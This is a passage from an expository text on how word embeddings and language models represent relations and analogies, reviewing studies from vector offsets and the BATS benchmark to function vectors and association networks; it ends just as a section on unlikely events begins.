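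Researchers have not yet settled how closely real vectors meet this condition, or why. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) argues that pulling words that occur together closer than words that don't is enough to produce the parallel lines. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) rejects an explanation based on paraphrases, and concludes that the regularities are real but that their mechanism needs more research.

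In the bear example, the offset records how the contexts of "hiker" differ from those of "bear", not that bears sometimes attack hikers. It would be the same if bears and hikers never met. A vector learned for the pair, from sentences that mention both words, could include information about the attacks, but an offset between two separately learned vectors includes it only if the attacks affect each word's contexts.

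### The word nearest the landing point

Real offsets are less tidy than the ones in the bear example. In these invented figures, "queen" often occurs near "guitar" because of the rock band:

| | throne | he | she | guitar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| woman | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| king | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| queen | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

King − man + woman is (4, 1, 2, 0). Its cosine similarity is 0.86 with "king", 0.77 with "queen", 0.49 with "woman" and 0.20 with "man". The nearest word is "king", so the literal answer to "man is to woman as king is to what?" is "king".

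Researchers avoid such answers by excluding the three input words. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) tested the effect of this exclusion with word2vec vectors on the Google set, the standard analogy problems made by Mikolov and colleagues. When the input words were allowed, the nearest word was the start word b in 93% of cases and a\* in another 5%. A program that succeeds only because of the exclusion gives weaker evidence that the offset leads to the right point in the vector space, though Linzen acknowledges that people also rule out the input words when they solve analogies.

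It would be natural to suppose that the offsets are too short to get away from the start word. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, found that they are actually about as long as the word vectors themselves. The trouble is their direction. When all the word vectors have length 1, the right answer b\* is closer than b to the landing point only if

(a\* − a) · (b\* − b) > 1 − cos(b, b\*)

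If the words in each pair are the same distance apart, this simplifies to a cosine above ½ between the two offsets, or an angle of less than 60 degrees. The offsets in the toy table have a cosine of 0.27. In the word2vec vectors that Fournier and colleagues tested, the average cosine between offsets for the same relation was about 0.30 for grammatical endings and lower for other relations. Adding a typical offset to the start word therefore gives a point whose nearest word is still the start word.

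Once the start word is excluded, its nearest neighbour has a good chance of being chosen. Linzen tested a rule that ignores the example pair, a and a\*, and returns the word closest to b. It got 70% of plurals right, because the nearest word to a singular noun is often its plural, as with "banana" and "bananas". Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it got 45% of plurals right. Across all 14 categories, accuracy averaged 0.60 for 3CosAdd and 0.24 for the rule that ignores the example pair.

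So the offset does contribute something, but how much depends on the direction of the question. When Linzen reversed the problems about US cities, asking for a city given its state, accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.17. Many cities share a state, so there is little reason to expect the offset from Illinois to Chicago to match the one from California to Sacramento. Accuracy also fell for well-known capitals, from 0.90 to 0.53, even though each country in that category has one capital and both directions use the same offsets.

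### Results by relation

The Google set is also an easy test, because it covers few relations and 57% of its questions about meaning concern countries and their capitals. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, introduced a broader test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, which combine into roughly 98,000 questions. Ten relations are inflections (student, students), ten are derivations (create, recreate), ten are lexicographic relations such as parts and opposites, and ten are encyclopedic facts such as capitals and the sounds animals make. GloVe vectors that scored 80% on the Google set scored 28.5% on BATS.

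The averages hide large differences between relations. These are some of the results for vectors made by applying SVD to a PMI table, with a window of three words:

| Relation | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Athens, Greece | 77% |
| Regular plural | student, students | 71% |
| Opposites | up, down | 33% |
| Country and language | Bolivia, Spanish | 28% |
| Male and female | actor, actress | 25% |
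| Colour | blood, red | 18% |
| Substance | sea, water | 5% |
| Broader category | plum, fruit | 4% |
| Part | car, engine | 3% |
| Animal sound | dog, bark | 3% |
| Animal young | cat, kitten | 2% |
| Animal shelter | fox, den | 0% |

Capitals are an example of what Do and colleagues call referenced knowledge, which people get from books and schools. Parts, substances and animal sounds are closer to common sense, and the method almost never gets them right. The 18% for colours may overstate what the vectors capture, since there are so few common colour words that guessing among them would sometimes give the right answer. A typical mistake was to complete "cherry is to red as potato is to" with "potatoes".

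Opposites score 33%, which is fairly good for a relation that no constant offset can represent. If adding d to "up" gives "down", then adding d to "down" should give "up", since each is the opposite of the other. Both can be true only if d is zero. The score is probably due to opposites being close neighbours. When closeness doesn't help, the answers can be odd. *Words, Concepts, and the Geometry of Analogy* (2016) reports that word2vec completes "elephant is to mouse as big is to" with "huge".

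In *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) found that accuracy on BATS fell as the answer got further from the input words, with both GloVe and word2vec. In nearly 40% of the questions answered correctly with GloVe, the start word was among the answer's ten or so nearest neighbours. In over 40% of the questions with poor GloVe results, the start word was more than 90 places down the answer's list of neighbours.

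Better training can't solve this by moving related words together. "Lemon" would have to be close to "peel", "juice", "tree", "sour" and "yellow", and each of those close to everything related to it. As Rogers and colleagues point out, there are thousands of relations, and no set of vectors could keep all related words close.

The offsets are irregular even where the relation looks simple. Rogers and colleagues tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using ten example pairs with the same prefix. Only the offset from "apply" to "reapply" gave "remarry". "Acquire" and "reacquire" gave "fiancée", "tell" and "retell" gave "betrothed", and "appear" and "reappear" gave "marries". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same in every case, so it can't explain why only one of the ten pairs worked.

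Some of the failures come from flaws in the test. The right answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is "white", but the rule excludes it because it is an input word. Other questions have several reasonable answers. If a trout's place is the river, a lion's might be the den, the savanna or the zoo, depending on which feature of rivers one has in mind. BATS accepts more than one answer to some questions, but it can't list every reasonable one.

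### What remains without the neighbours

Low accuracy could mean that the vectors lack a relation or only that 3CosAdd fails to find it. Fournier and colleagues designed a measure that doesn't depend on neighbours. They take all the offsets for a relation, such as France to Paris and China to Beijing, and compute the cosine between every two of them. Then they shuffle the endings, giving France to Beijing and China to Paris, and do the same. The pairing score is the chance that a cosine between two true offsets is higher than a cosine between two shuffled ones, so 0.5 means that the true pairs are no more parallel than the shuffled ones. These are the results for GloVe:

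| Type of relation | Accuracy, input words excluded | Accuracy, input words allowed | Average cosine between offsets | Pairing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Derivation | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Lexicographic | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

Fournier and colleagues conclude that word vectors encode some relations as directions. The evidence is strong for grammar and much weaker for facts about the world, but there is hardly any for part-whole relations, opposites and synonyms.

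The shuffled pairs also show why parallel offsets can mislead. With word2vec, the average cosine between true encyclopedic offsets was 0.198, and shuffling the second words among the pairs reduced it only to 0.170. Countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another, so the offset from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction, even from France to London. Most of the parallelism comes from the difference between the two classes of word, and only a little from which capital belongs to which country.

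A program can still make good use of the classes. LRCos, a method proposed by Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, trains a classifier to recognise words of the right class and then picks a likely member close to the start word. Rogers and colleagues describe it as finding the word closest to "king" that belongs to the class of women. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) reports that with GloVe vectors, LRCos raised accuracy from 26% to 44% on encyclopedic relations, but only from 6% to 9% on lexicographic relations.

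The vectors therefore contain more than 3CosAdd finds, just as they contain properties that cosine similarity doesn't show. But LRCos finds the capital of Nepal by looking for the capital city most associated with Nepal, so it doesn't check the relation either. This works because countries and their capitals appear in the same texts. It would be less useful for deciding which of two equally familiar objects is part of the other.

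### Easy, difficult and impossible relations

A single example pair is a poor guide to a relation, but many pairs might work better. Gupta, Boleda and Padó tested this in *Distributed Prediction of Relations for Entities* (2017), using facts from Freebase, a large database about people, places, books and other things. One of their models averages the offsets of all the training pairs for a relation and adds the average to the start word's vector. The other is a small neural network that takes the start word and the relation as input and can learn more complicated transformations.

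The models' scores are mean reciprocal ranks, the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the right answer in the model's list. A right answer in first place counts as 1, and a right answer in fourth place counts as 0.25. Guessing the most frequent answers for each relation scored 0.06, the average offset scored 0.14 and the network scored 0.22. The network did well (above 0.3) on a quarter of the relations and badly (below 0.1) on 45% of them.

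The network scored 0.77 for the continent a country is in, compared with 0.29 for the average offset. It scored 0.01 for a country's disputed territories and for the breeds of horse that come from it. The two models also made different mistakes. For the capital of Nepal, the average offset gave "Nepal", while the network gave "Dhaka", the capital of Bangladesh. The network had learned to produce capitals but did not always match them to the right country.

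Gupta and colleagues found that how often a relation occurred made little difference overall, although they had expected rare relations to be hard. Whether a relation had many answers for each start word mattered more. If a model learns that the United States contains Texas, Ohio and 48 other states, it will tend to predict the average of their vectors, which isn't much like any of them.

Relations were also hard when no single word in the context indicated them. A country's former currency may appear often in text about the country, but a pattern such as "used to pay with" identifies it, and counts of neighbouring words don't preserve such patterns. Relations with neither problem were easy, those with one were difficult, and Gupta and colleagues call those with both "essentially impossible" for such models.

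These problems matter for common-sense reasoning because many everyday relations have both of them. A car has hundreds of parts. A newspaper is for reading, but people also wrap fish in it, light fires with it and hold it over their heads in the rain. Sentences about these uses show what the newspaper is for mainly through their grammar. The experiment doesn't test such relations directly, because Freebase contains named things like Nepal and not newspapers in general, but the causes that Gupta and colleagues identify would apply to them too.

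### People's analogies

Rumelhart and Abrahamson meant the parallelogram as a theory of how people reason. Peterson and colleagues tested it by asking almost 500 people to complete analogies, some between dissimilar domains, as in "answer is to riddle as key is to lock". Each problem got about 30 answers. The researchers used each rule they tested to rank the whole vocabulary of word2vec or GloVe, then checked where people's answers ranked.

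One rule was the parallelogram. A simpler rule did not use the example pair and ranked words only by their similarity to the third word, which is "goldfish" in "wrench is to toolbox as goldfish is to what?" Where the two rules ranked an answer differently, the simpler rule ranked it higher 54% of the time with word2vec and 57% of the time with GloVe. The two rules were about equally good at predicting the most common answer to each problem. A somewhat more complex rule, which searches near either the second or the third word depending on which is closer to the first, did better than the parallelogram with GloVe but not with word2vec.

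Thinking up an analogy is hard, and people might fall back on similarity instead, so Peterson and colleagues also asked people to rate how alike two relations were. The cosine between offsets matched these ratings best for relations like the one between farmer and tractor. It failed completely for relations between similar words and between opposites. Raters agreed about as well on those relations as on the others, so noisy ratings don't seem to explain the failure. The ratings also depended on the order in which the pairs appeared, which a cosine can't reproduce. Tversky had found the same order effect in comparisons between countries.

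In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) suspected that the parallelogram had failed because people are bad at producing analogies, rather than because it misdescribes good ones. They gave 846 of the same problems to six language models, and asked 390 people to rate the models' answers and the earlier human answers from 1 to 7.

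Raters preferred the answers of five of the six models to the human answers, but by at most 0.18 points on average. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", models gave "shock", which raters scored at 6.38, while the best human answer was "chaos", at 5.62. The models' answers also fitted parallelograms in GloVe's space better than the human answers did, and the better they fitted by comparison, the more raters preferred them. Answers closer to the third word were rated no higher, and if anything slightly lower.

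The advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers. No model then did significantly better than people, and two did slightly worse. The most common answer made up 64% of human responses and 85% of the models', so many less common, weaker answers had lowered people's average. But even among the common answers, those that fitted the parallelogram better tended to get higher ratings.

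This reasonably supports the parallelogram as a description of good analogies, although the relationship is loose. Across individual answers, the fit with GloVe correlated with the ratings at only 0.16 to 0.19, depending on how Liu and colleagues measured it. Training the vectors to form better parallelograms raised the correlation to between 0.22 and 0.24, which still leaves about 95% of the variation in ratings unexplained.

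This is much weaker evidence that language models find analogies by adding and subtracting vectors. Across the whole range of answers, similarity to the third word was still a better predictor than the parallelogram of which answers the models produced. Liu and colleagues also extracted vectors from inside the four models that allowed it. Parallelograms among those vectors predicted the ratings less well than parallelograms in GloVe, which had no part in producing the answers. A model's answers could fit parallelograms even if the model computes no offsets.

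### The same arithmetic on newer vectors

Mahajan and colleagues ran 3CosAdd on BATS with vectors from 13 models, giving each model single words without a sentence around them and excluding the input words from the answers. These are the accuracies for five of them:

| | All of BATS | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada (OpenAI's text-embedding model) | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
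| GloVe | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| word2vec | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| LLaMA 2 (Meta) | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA 3 (Meta) | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Ada has the best overall score, but nearly all of its lead over GloVe comes from derived words such as "happiness" and "recreate". This may be because Ada builds words from pieces of spelling, so "create" and "recreate" share a piece. On encyclopedic relations, Ada gets less than half as many right as GloVe, which is eight years older.

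The low scores for LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3 are weak evidence of what those models can do. Mahajan and colleagues took each word's vector from the model's last layer, which is trained to predict the next word, not to compare words. Ranjan found that a short prompt can greatly change a model's similarity scores, which suggests that a single word is also a poor input. Mahajan and colleagues cite Linzen's and Fournier's criticisms of the analogy test and decline to call any of the vectors better than the others. When Liu and colleagues gave language models the same kind of problem as a question in words, the models did about as well as people.

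## Relations between distant concepts

Most pairs of words have cosines near zero, so "hail" is about as far from "teacher" as from "cup" by this measure, and the small differences between such scores could be noise. People can see connections between unlike things, such as a lemon and a tarnished coin, which the lemon's acid can clean. Psychologists have mostly studied closer pairs. *Strong structure in weak semantic similarity* (De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues, 2012) compared human similarity data for 372 concepts with scores calculated from a large database of word associations. The weakest similarities in the human data were stronger than 97% of the calculated ones.

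### Cup, teacher and hail

Few people could say how similar hail is to a teacher. De Deyne and colleagues made the question easier by showing people three words and asking which two were most related. For cup, teacher and hail, one of the researchers thought the odd one out was obviously "teacher", because a teacher is the only person of the three. Another thought it was obviously "hail", because hail is a substance, whereas cups and teachers can be counted.

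In *Structure at every scale*, De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues (2016) report four experiments in which people judged very dissimilar things in reliable and systematic ways. In one, they drew 300 Dutch nouns at random and grouped them into 100 triples. The words in each triple were about equally common and equally easy to picture, so people couldn't just pair the two familiar ones. Sixty-nine students chose a pair from each triple. In the median triple, 67% of them chose the same pair, whereas random choices would give the most popular pair only a little over a third of the votes. Agreement was better than chance for 97 of the 100 triples by one statistical test and for 89 by a more conventional one. When 30 other students had to answer as quickly as possible, the median fell to 57%.

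People agree less about their reasons. Danielle Navarro, who worked on these experiments, found nothing systematic in the explanations people gave (*Semantics and meaning*). In a later summary in *Evaluating human-like similarity biases at every scale in Large Language Models*, De Deyne (2024) reports that most choices rested on a scene or event that the two things could share, and fewer on common properties or categories. These accounts are compatible, since two people can both put a cup and a teacher in one scene but imagine different scenes.

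### Spreading activation

De Deyne and colleagues predicted the choices with a network of word associations. Volunteers had read Dutch cue words and written down the first three words that came to mind for each, which produced over 3 million responses to 12,571 cues. Each word in the network is a node, and the link from one word to another is weighted by the share of responses to the first word that were the second word. Even with this much data, the network has only about 1.2% of the possible links.

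A cosine between two rows of this network measures how far two words lead directly to the same responses. If they have no response in common, it is zero. Spreading activation, an idea psychologists developed in the 1960s and 1970s, follows the links further. Imagine starting at a word, moving to one of its associates at random in proportion to the weights, and then moving on from there in the same way. If P is the table of weights, P² contains the probability of getting from any word to any other in exactly two steps, P³ the probability for three steps, and so on. The score adds them all up:

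S = I + αP + α²P² + α³P³ + … = (I − αP)⁻¹

The term I stands for paths of no steps, which lead from each word to itself. The number α is less than 1, so longer paths count for less. De Deyne and colleagues set α to 0.6, which gives paths of one, two and three steps weights of 0.6, 0.36 and about 0.22.

Suppose 20% of the responses to "lemon" are "yellow", and 5% of the responses to "yellow" are "taxi" (these figures are invented). The path through "yellow" then adds 0.36 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0036 to the score for lemon and taxi, although nobody answers "lemon" with "taxi". Other paths add small amounts too, so two words score highly if many short paths join them. In Navarro's example, cup, teacher and hail have no direct links to one another, but cup and teacher have the most short paths between them and were also the pair people chose most often.

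Across the Dutch triples, spreading activation scores correlated at 0.55 with people's choices, compared with 0.38 for the cosine on the same network. When De Deyne and colleagues used only the first response to each cue, which makes the network sparser, the correlation fell to 0.19 for the cosine but only to 0.48 for spreading activation. Much of the information about distant pairs is therefore in the indirect links.

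### The same task with text

In *Predicting human similarity judgments with distributional models*, De Deyne, Perfors and Navarro (2016) compared an English association network, built from about 85,000 people's responses, with vectors learned from 2.16 billion words of film subtitles, fiction, journalism, web pages and simple encyclopedia articles. They collected choices from 40 native speakers for 100 new triples of words that were not directly associated with each other, such as branch, rocket and sheet.

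In this version, spreading activation produces new word vectors. De Deyne and colleagues applied positive PMI to the table of path scores and compared the resulting rows by cosine similarity. "Tiger" had 92 associates and gained roughly 559 more, including "zebra", "claws" and "carnivore", which nobody had given as a response to "tiger".

De Deyne's 2024 study added GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. The correlations with people's choices in the English triples were:

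| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.52 |
| Association network with spreading activation | 0.74 to 0.76 |
| GPT-4, rating the pairs in a triple together | 0.84 |
| GPT-4, rating one pair at a time | 0.85 |

Word2vec's result is better than one might expect if low cosines were pure noise, so differences between low cosines apparently contain some information about which of two word pairs people find more related. Karlgren and Kanerva, however, would have a program return no answer for pairs with low cosines.

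The cosine also can't fully explain why word2vec does worse, because the association network uses it too. The two models are built from different data. De Deyne and colleagues point out that "yellow" is one of the strongest associates of "banana", although the two words seldom occur together in text because of reporting bias.

However, the network has an unfair advantage because it uses one set of human responses to predict another. Leaving out directly associated words prevents it from copying the answer, but the associations still come from people who have seen bananas. The network describes what people know without explaining how a program could learn it. Navarro says she doesn't know why the network works so well, and suspects it may just be a flexible way of summarising a lot of data.

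GPT-4's results are stronger evidence about what a program can learn, though it was trained on images and human feedback as well as text. De Deyne asked it to explain how the words in each pair were related and then rate the relation from 0 to 20. For clown, rabbit and finger, it suggested that a clown might pull a rabbit out of a hat, that clowns use their fingers for tricks and make-up, and that people stroke rabbits with their fingers. The older GPT-3.5 did worse, often because it found no relation between the words in a pair. The ratings predicted the choices slightly better when the instructions were to rate relatedness rather than similarity (0.85 against 0.80).

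De Deyne presents this as an answer to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1972 argument that similarity is too flexible to explain much, because any two things are alike in countless ways. The agreement counts against the claim that people's judgments of unlike things are arbitrary. But reasoning requires knowing which connection holds, and a program could predict that people will pair the clown with the rabbit without representing anything about hats.

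### What kind of link is it?

The links in an association network have no labels. "Dog" is linked to "cat" (another animal), "tail" (a part), "park" (a place) and "friend" (an attitude towards dogs), but a path through the network doesn't show which type of relation each link represents. De Deyne, Liu and Frermann tested whether GPT-4 could supply the labels (*Can GPT-4 Recover Latent Semantic Relational Information from Word Associations?*, 2024). They gave it definitions and examples of each type of relation and asked it to classify word pairs that people had already classified.

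On two sets of word associations, GPT-4 chose the right broad type of relation, such as category or situation, for 71 to 76% of the pairs. Its accuracy was only 46 to 52% for finer types, such as whether one word names a broader category than the other or both belong to the same category. In the set where the researchers could compare two trained annotators, the annotators agreed on 88% of broad types and 81% of finer ones.

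GPT-4 tended to label words as synonyms when they had some other relation. For example, it classified "lonely" and "depressed" as synonyms, whereas the annotators had labelled the second as a result of the first. The difference matters for reasoning because knowing that loneliness can cause depression lets you predict what may happen to a lonely person. Some of the disagreement arose because a pair can have more than one relation, but GPT-4 could give only one. GPT-4 also had to label 100 pairs at a time, which may have lowered its accuracy.

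### Far analogies

Analogies can test knowledge of a relation without requiring its name. In a near analogy, both word pairs come from the same domain, as in "blindness is to sight as deafness is to hearing". In a far analogy, they come from different domains, as in "blindness is to sight as poverty is to money". *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors* (Kang, Wu and Lu, 2026) uses 40 problems of each kind from an earlier brain study. The far problems also include "furnace is to coal as stomach is to food" and "thermometer is to temperature as polygraph is to honesty".

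In the analogy "blindness is to sight as deafness is to hearing", a program could guess "hearing" from "deafness" alone because the two words are so closely associated. If "poverty" replaces "deafness", there are many associated words, such as "hunger", "crime" and "debt", and only the first pair indicates that the answer should be what a poor person lacks. The parallelogram rule is unlikely to help much here, since it depends heavily on the answer being close to the input words.

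Language models also do worse on far analogies than on near ones. Kang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among a model's five most probable words. Meta's 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 solved 87.5% of the near problems but only 57.5% of the far ones.

### Function vectors

A model might fail at a far analogy because it has no representation of the relation, or because the short prompt doesn't lead it to use the one it has. Kang and colleagues investigated this with function vectors, which Eric Todd and colleagues introduced in 2023. Like a vector offset, a function vector represents a relation, but it comes from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt.

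To extract the vector for opposites, researchers give the model prompts that list several pairs, such as "new: old" and "short: long", followed by a word whose opposite it must produce. They record the average output of each attention head, a component that moves information from one position in the text to another. They then shuffle the answers so that the pairs no longer have a consistent relation. They insert the recorded average for one head at a time while the model processes these shuffled prompts, and measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that raise it most, usually about ten.

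Researchers can then give the model only the word "rich" and add the function vector to its activations at a middle layer. If the vector represents opposites, the model should output "poor".

Kang and colleagues improved the vectors by training them on a few more pairs, sometimes as few as ten. They adjusted the numbers in the vectors to make the right answers more probable and left the model unchanged. On a set of simple relations, such as opposites, plurals and capitals, GPT-J (an open model from 2021) gave the right answer 5% of the time without a vector, 54% with the original vectors and 87% with the trained ones. The gain from 54% to 87% is more informative than the 5%, which isn't a fair measure of what GPT-J knows because a bare word doesn't indicate which relation the researchers want. On a harder set of relations, including causes, purposes and parts, the proportion of right answers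 among the top five rose from 30% to 61%.

The trained vectors also brought the model closer to people's judgments of which relations are alike. For example, people consider "black:white" more like "happy:sad" than like "happy:joyful". With the trained vectors, the correlation between GPT-J's activations and such judgments rose from 0.42 to 0.79 in one experiment and from 0.61 to 0.83 in another.

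A far analogy may involve a relation for which nobody has extracted a vector, so Kang and colleagues combined the vectors they had:

v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₁₈v₁₁₈

For "nose is to scent as antenna is to what?", the researchers inserted each of 118 vectors into the model and measured how probable it made "scent" as a continuation of "nose". Vectors that made "scent" probable generally received larger weights, after an adjustment learned from 2,430 practice analogies. The researchers then inserted the weighted combination of the vectors while the model completed "antenna", where the expected answer is "signal".

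| Model | Near, alone | Near, with combined vector | Far, alone | Far, with combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50% | 58.5% | 22.5% | 44.5% |
| GPT-J | 75% | 78% | 42.5% | 61% |
| LLaMA 2 | 77.5% | 74.5% | 60% | 74.5% |

LLaMA 3.1 also gained 16.5 points on the far problems. The gains on near problems were smaller or negative, perhaps because simple association already works well there and the combined vector leads the model away from it.

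With 40 problems, a gain of 18.5 points means seven or eight more correct answers, and the results varied quite a lot between training runs. The relations also weren't entirely new. The word pairs in the far problems did not appear in the training data, but the 118 relations included opposites, causes and purposes, which probably cover much of what connects blindness to sight or a furnace to coal. Still, a vector trained on other word pairs improved the answers without changing the models' parameters, so the models probably contained more information about the relations than their unaided answers showed.

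### Where the relation goes missing

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, looked for the point at which models lose the relation. They used prompts such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept only analogies for which the model could state both facts when asked directly, so missing facts couldn't explain a failure. They also removed analogies the model could solve without the first pair. For each of three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they sampled 500 analogies that the model solved and 500 that it didn't.

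They first blocked the end of the prompt from drawing on earlier positions, one at a time. Blocking "*Persuasion*" made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" had a larger effect, mainly in the model's middle and upper layers. The information needed for the answer therefore seems to collect at those two positions.

To find out what information the activations held, Lee and colleagues copied them into another prompt, where the same model described them in words. Facts about the individual people and books were present whether or not the model had solved the analogy, but the relation "author of" was missing much more often when it had failed. A model can therefore represent Jane Austen and *1984* well but lose the connection between an author and a book.

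In other cases the model seemed to have the relation but didn't apply it. Lee and colleagues took failed analogies about authors, composers and official languages and replaced the first pair with one from a solved analogy about the same relation. This corrected 32 to 38% of the failures, depending on the model. For the rest, they copied the activations at the second word, "Jane Austen" in the example, to the position of "as", which corrected another 26 to 38%. People, by contrast, mostly have trouble finding the relation and can apply it fairly easily once they have it, according to earlier research that Lee and colleagues cite.

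The figures for copying are probably somewhat too high, because Lee and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and reported the best one. Authors and official languages are also the kind of information found in reference works, so the results may not apply to everyday relations.

Lee and colleagues also used short stories, where an analogy depends on several relations at once. Missing a train but meeting a dear friend is analogous to getting injured but coming back stronger, because something good follows a misfortune in both. The models had to choose between an analogous story and a distractor that merely shared words with the original. Lee and colleagues compared the models' contextual vectors by cosine and counted the pairs of words, one from each story, that were each other's closest match. When a model chose correctly, the original story had more of these matches with the analogous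 story than with the distractor. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". Contextual vectors can evidently bring the corresponding parts of two situations closer together than the words' usual meanings would suggest.

### The same arrangement in different directions

Two domains might correspond even if no vector in one is close to any vector in the other. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman suggested in 1970 that a mental representation of a square need not be square, but should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. They called this a second-order isomorphism, meaning that the relations among the representations match the relations among the things, even if the representations don't resemble the things. Similarly, the relations among the vectors in one domain could match the relations among the vectors in the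 other.

Suppose four descriptions of water and four temperatures have these (invented) vectors:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| icy water | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| cool water | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| warm water | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| boiling water | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 °C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 °C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 35 °C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 °C | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The water words have nonzero values only in the first two columns and the temperatures only in the last two, so every cosine between a water word and a temperature is zero. Vector offsets don't relate the two groups either. The step from icy to cool water is (1, −2, 0, 0) and the step from 1 to 15 °C is (0, 0, 0, 2), so their cosine is also zero.

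The two domains have almost the same internal arrangement, although their steps point in completely different directions. The step from icy to cool water has a cosine of 0.80 with the step from cool to warm, but only 0.45 with the step from warm to boiling. For the matching temperatures, the cosines are 0.71 and 0.32. The four items in each domain have six steps between them, which form 15 pairs of steps. Ranking these pairs by cosine in each domain gives two rankings with a Spearman correlation of 0.99.

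Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, looked for this kind of match in gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. They call the steps "moves". To get a vector for each concept, they averaged the model's activations over texts in which the concept appeared and subtracted the average over texts in which it didn't. They assigned a typical temperature to each of 18 words and phrases for water, including "ice", "fog", "steam" and "hot water". The texts about water contained no numerical temperatures, and the texts about temperatures contained no water words.

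The 18 terms gave 49 moves from colder to warmer, which form 1,176 pairs. The arrangement of these moves correlated at 0.62 with the arrangement of the matching moves in degrees Celsius, but the average cosine between matching moves was only 0.07.

The correlation expected by chance is about 0.31, the average Cowley and colleagues found when they shuffled which word went with which temperature. It is above zero because moves that share an item are geometrically related whatever the labels are. In the toy example, swapping the labels of 15 and 100 °C lowers the correlation only from 0.99 to 0.76. But shuffling the real labels almost never produced a correlation as high as 0.62, and the results for Fahrenheit were nearly the same.

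Cowley and colleagues tested a possible simpler explanation, that boiling water and 100 °C share a component for "very hot". They used a program that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features, and found that the 20 strongest features for boiling water did not overlap with the 20 strongest for 100 °C.

They then tested three common metaphors. Each pairs items from two domains, such as "tiny" with "negligible", "attack" with "criticise" and "digest" with "comprehend". The texts used every word in its literal sense, so "attack" always meant an armed attack. The table gives the average cosine of matching moves at one layer of gemma-2-2b and the number of layers at which the arrangements matched better than chance. It also includes results for two larger models.

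| | Cosine of matching moves | gemma-2-2b | OLMo 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water and Celsius | 0.07 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Importance is size | 0.23 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Argument is war | 0.12 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Ideas are food | 0.11 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The evidence for the food metaphor is fragile. At one layer of gemma-2-2b, the match is no longer statistically significant after removing a single pair, "swallow" and "accept", whose vectors had failed a test of whether they made the model write about their concepts.

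Cowley and colleagues compared five professions, using six corresponding roles in each. For example, a doctor, a patient and a clinic correspond to a lawyer, a client and a law firm. Only two of the ten pairs of professions matched better than chance. The researchers suggest that professions are too close together, so other similarities hide the pattern. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and a test with six roles has little statistical power. Corresponding offsets between professions, such as doctor to lawyer and patient to client, did have cosines well above chance, averaging 0.36. Ordinary offsets may therefore work better for neighbouring domains, while comparing arrangements adds more for distant ones.

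A model can encode a correspondence between water and temperature that the cosine similarity between the two domains barely reflects. However, Cowley and colleagues tested language models, and word2vec or GloVe might not have the same structure.

Part of the result may also have a less interesting explanation. Temperatures form a scale, and so do words for size and importance. If a model orders each scale sensibly, any two scales might match, even if the model has never connected them. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule this out, because it also destroys the order of the scale. Comparing unrelated scales, such as temperature and importance, would be a better test. The war metaphor is less open to this objection because attacks, allies and ceasefires don't form a scale.

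Cowley and colleagues also supplied the matching themselves, because trying every possible one would have taken too much computation. Anyone using the method would therefore need to know beforehand that "attack" corresponds to "criticise". They did not show that the models use the shared arrangement when answering questions. To show this, researchers would have to trace the computation inside a model, for example by disturbing the arrangement of the water words and checking whether the model then gives the wrong temperature for steam.

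## Events that are unlikely but possible

*Symbol Grounding and Meaning* (Glenberg and Robertson, 2000) used 18 scenarios to compare people's judgments of plans with LSA's cosines. In one, Marissa has forgotten to bring her pillow on a camping trip. She could stuff an old sweater with clothes, as campers often do, or with leaves, which few people have tried. She could not stuff it with water, which would run out through the wool. Clothes and leaves differ in typicality, or how usual the event is, while leaves and water differ in possibility, or whether the plan could work.

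### Leaves, water and LSA

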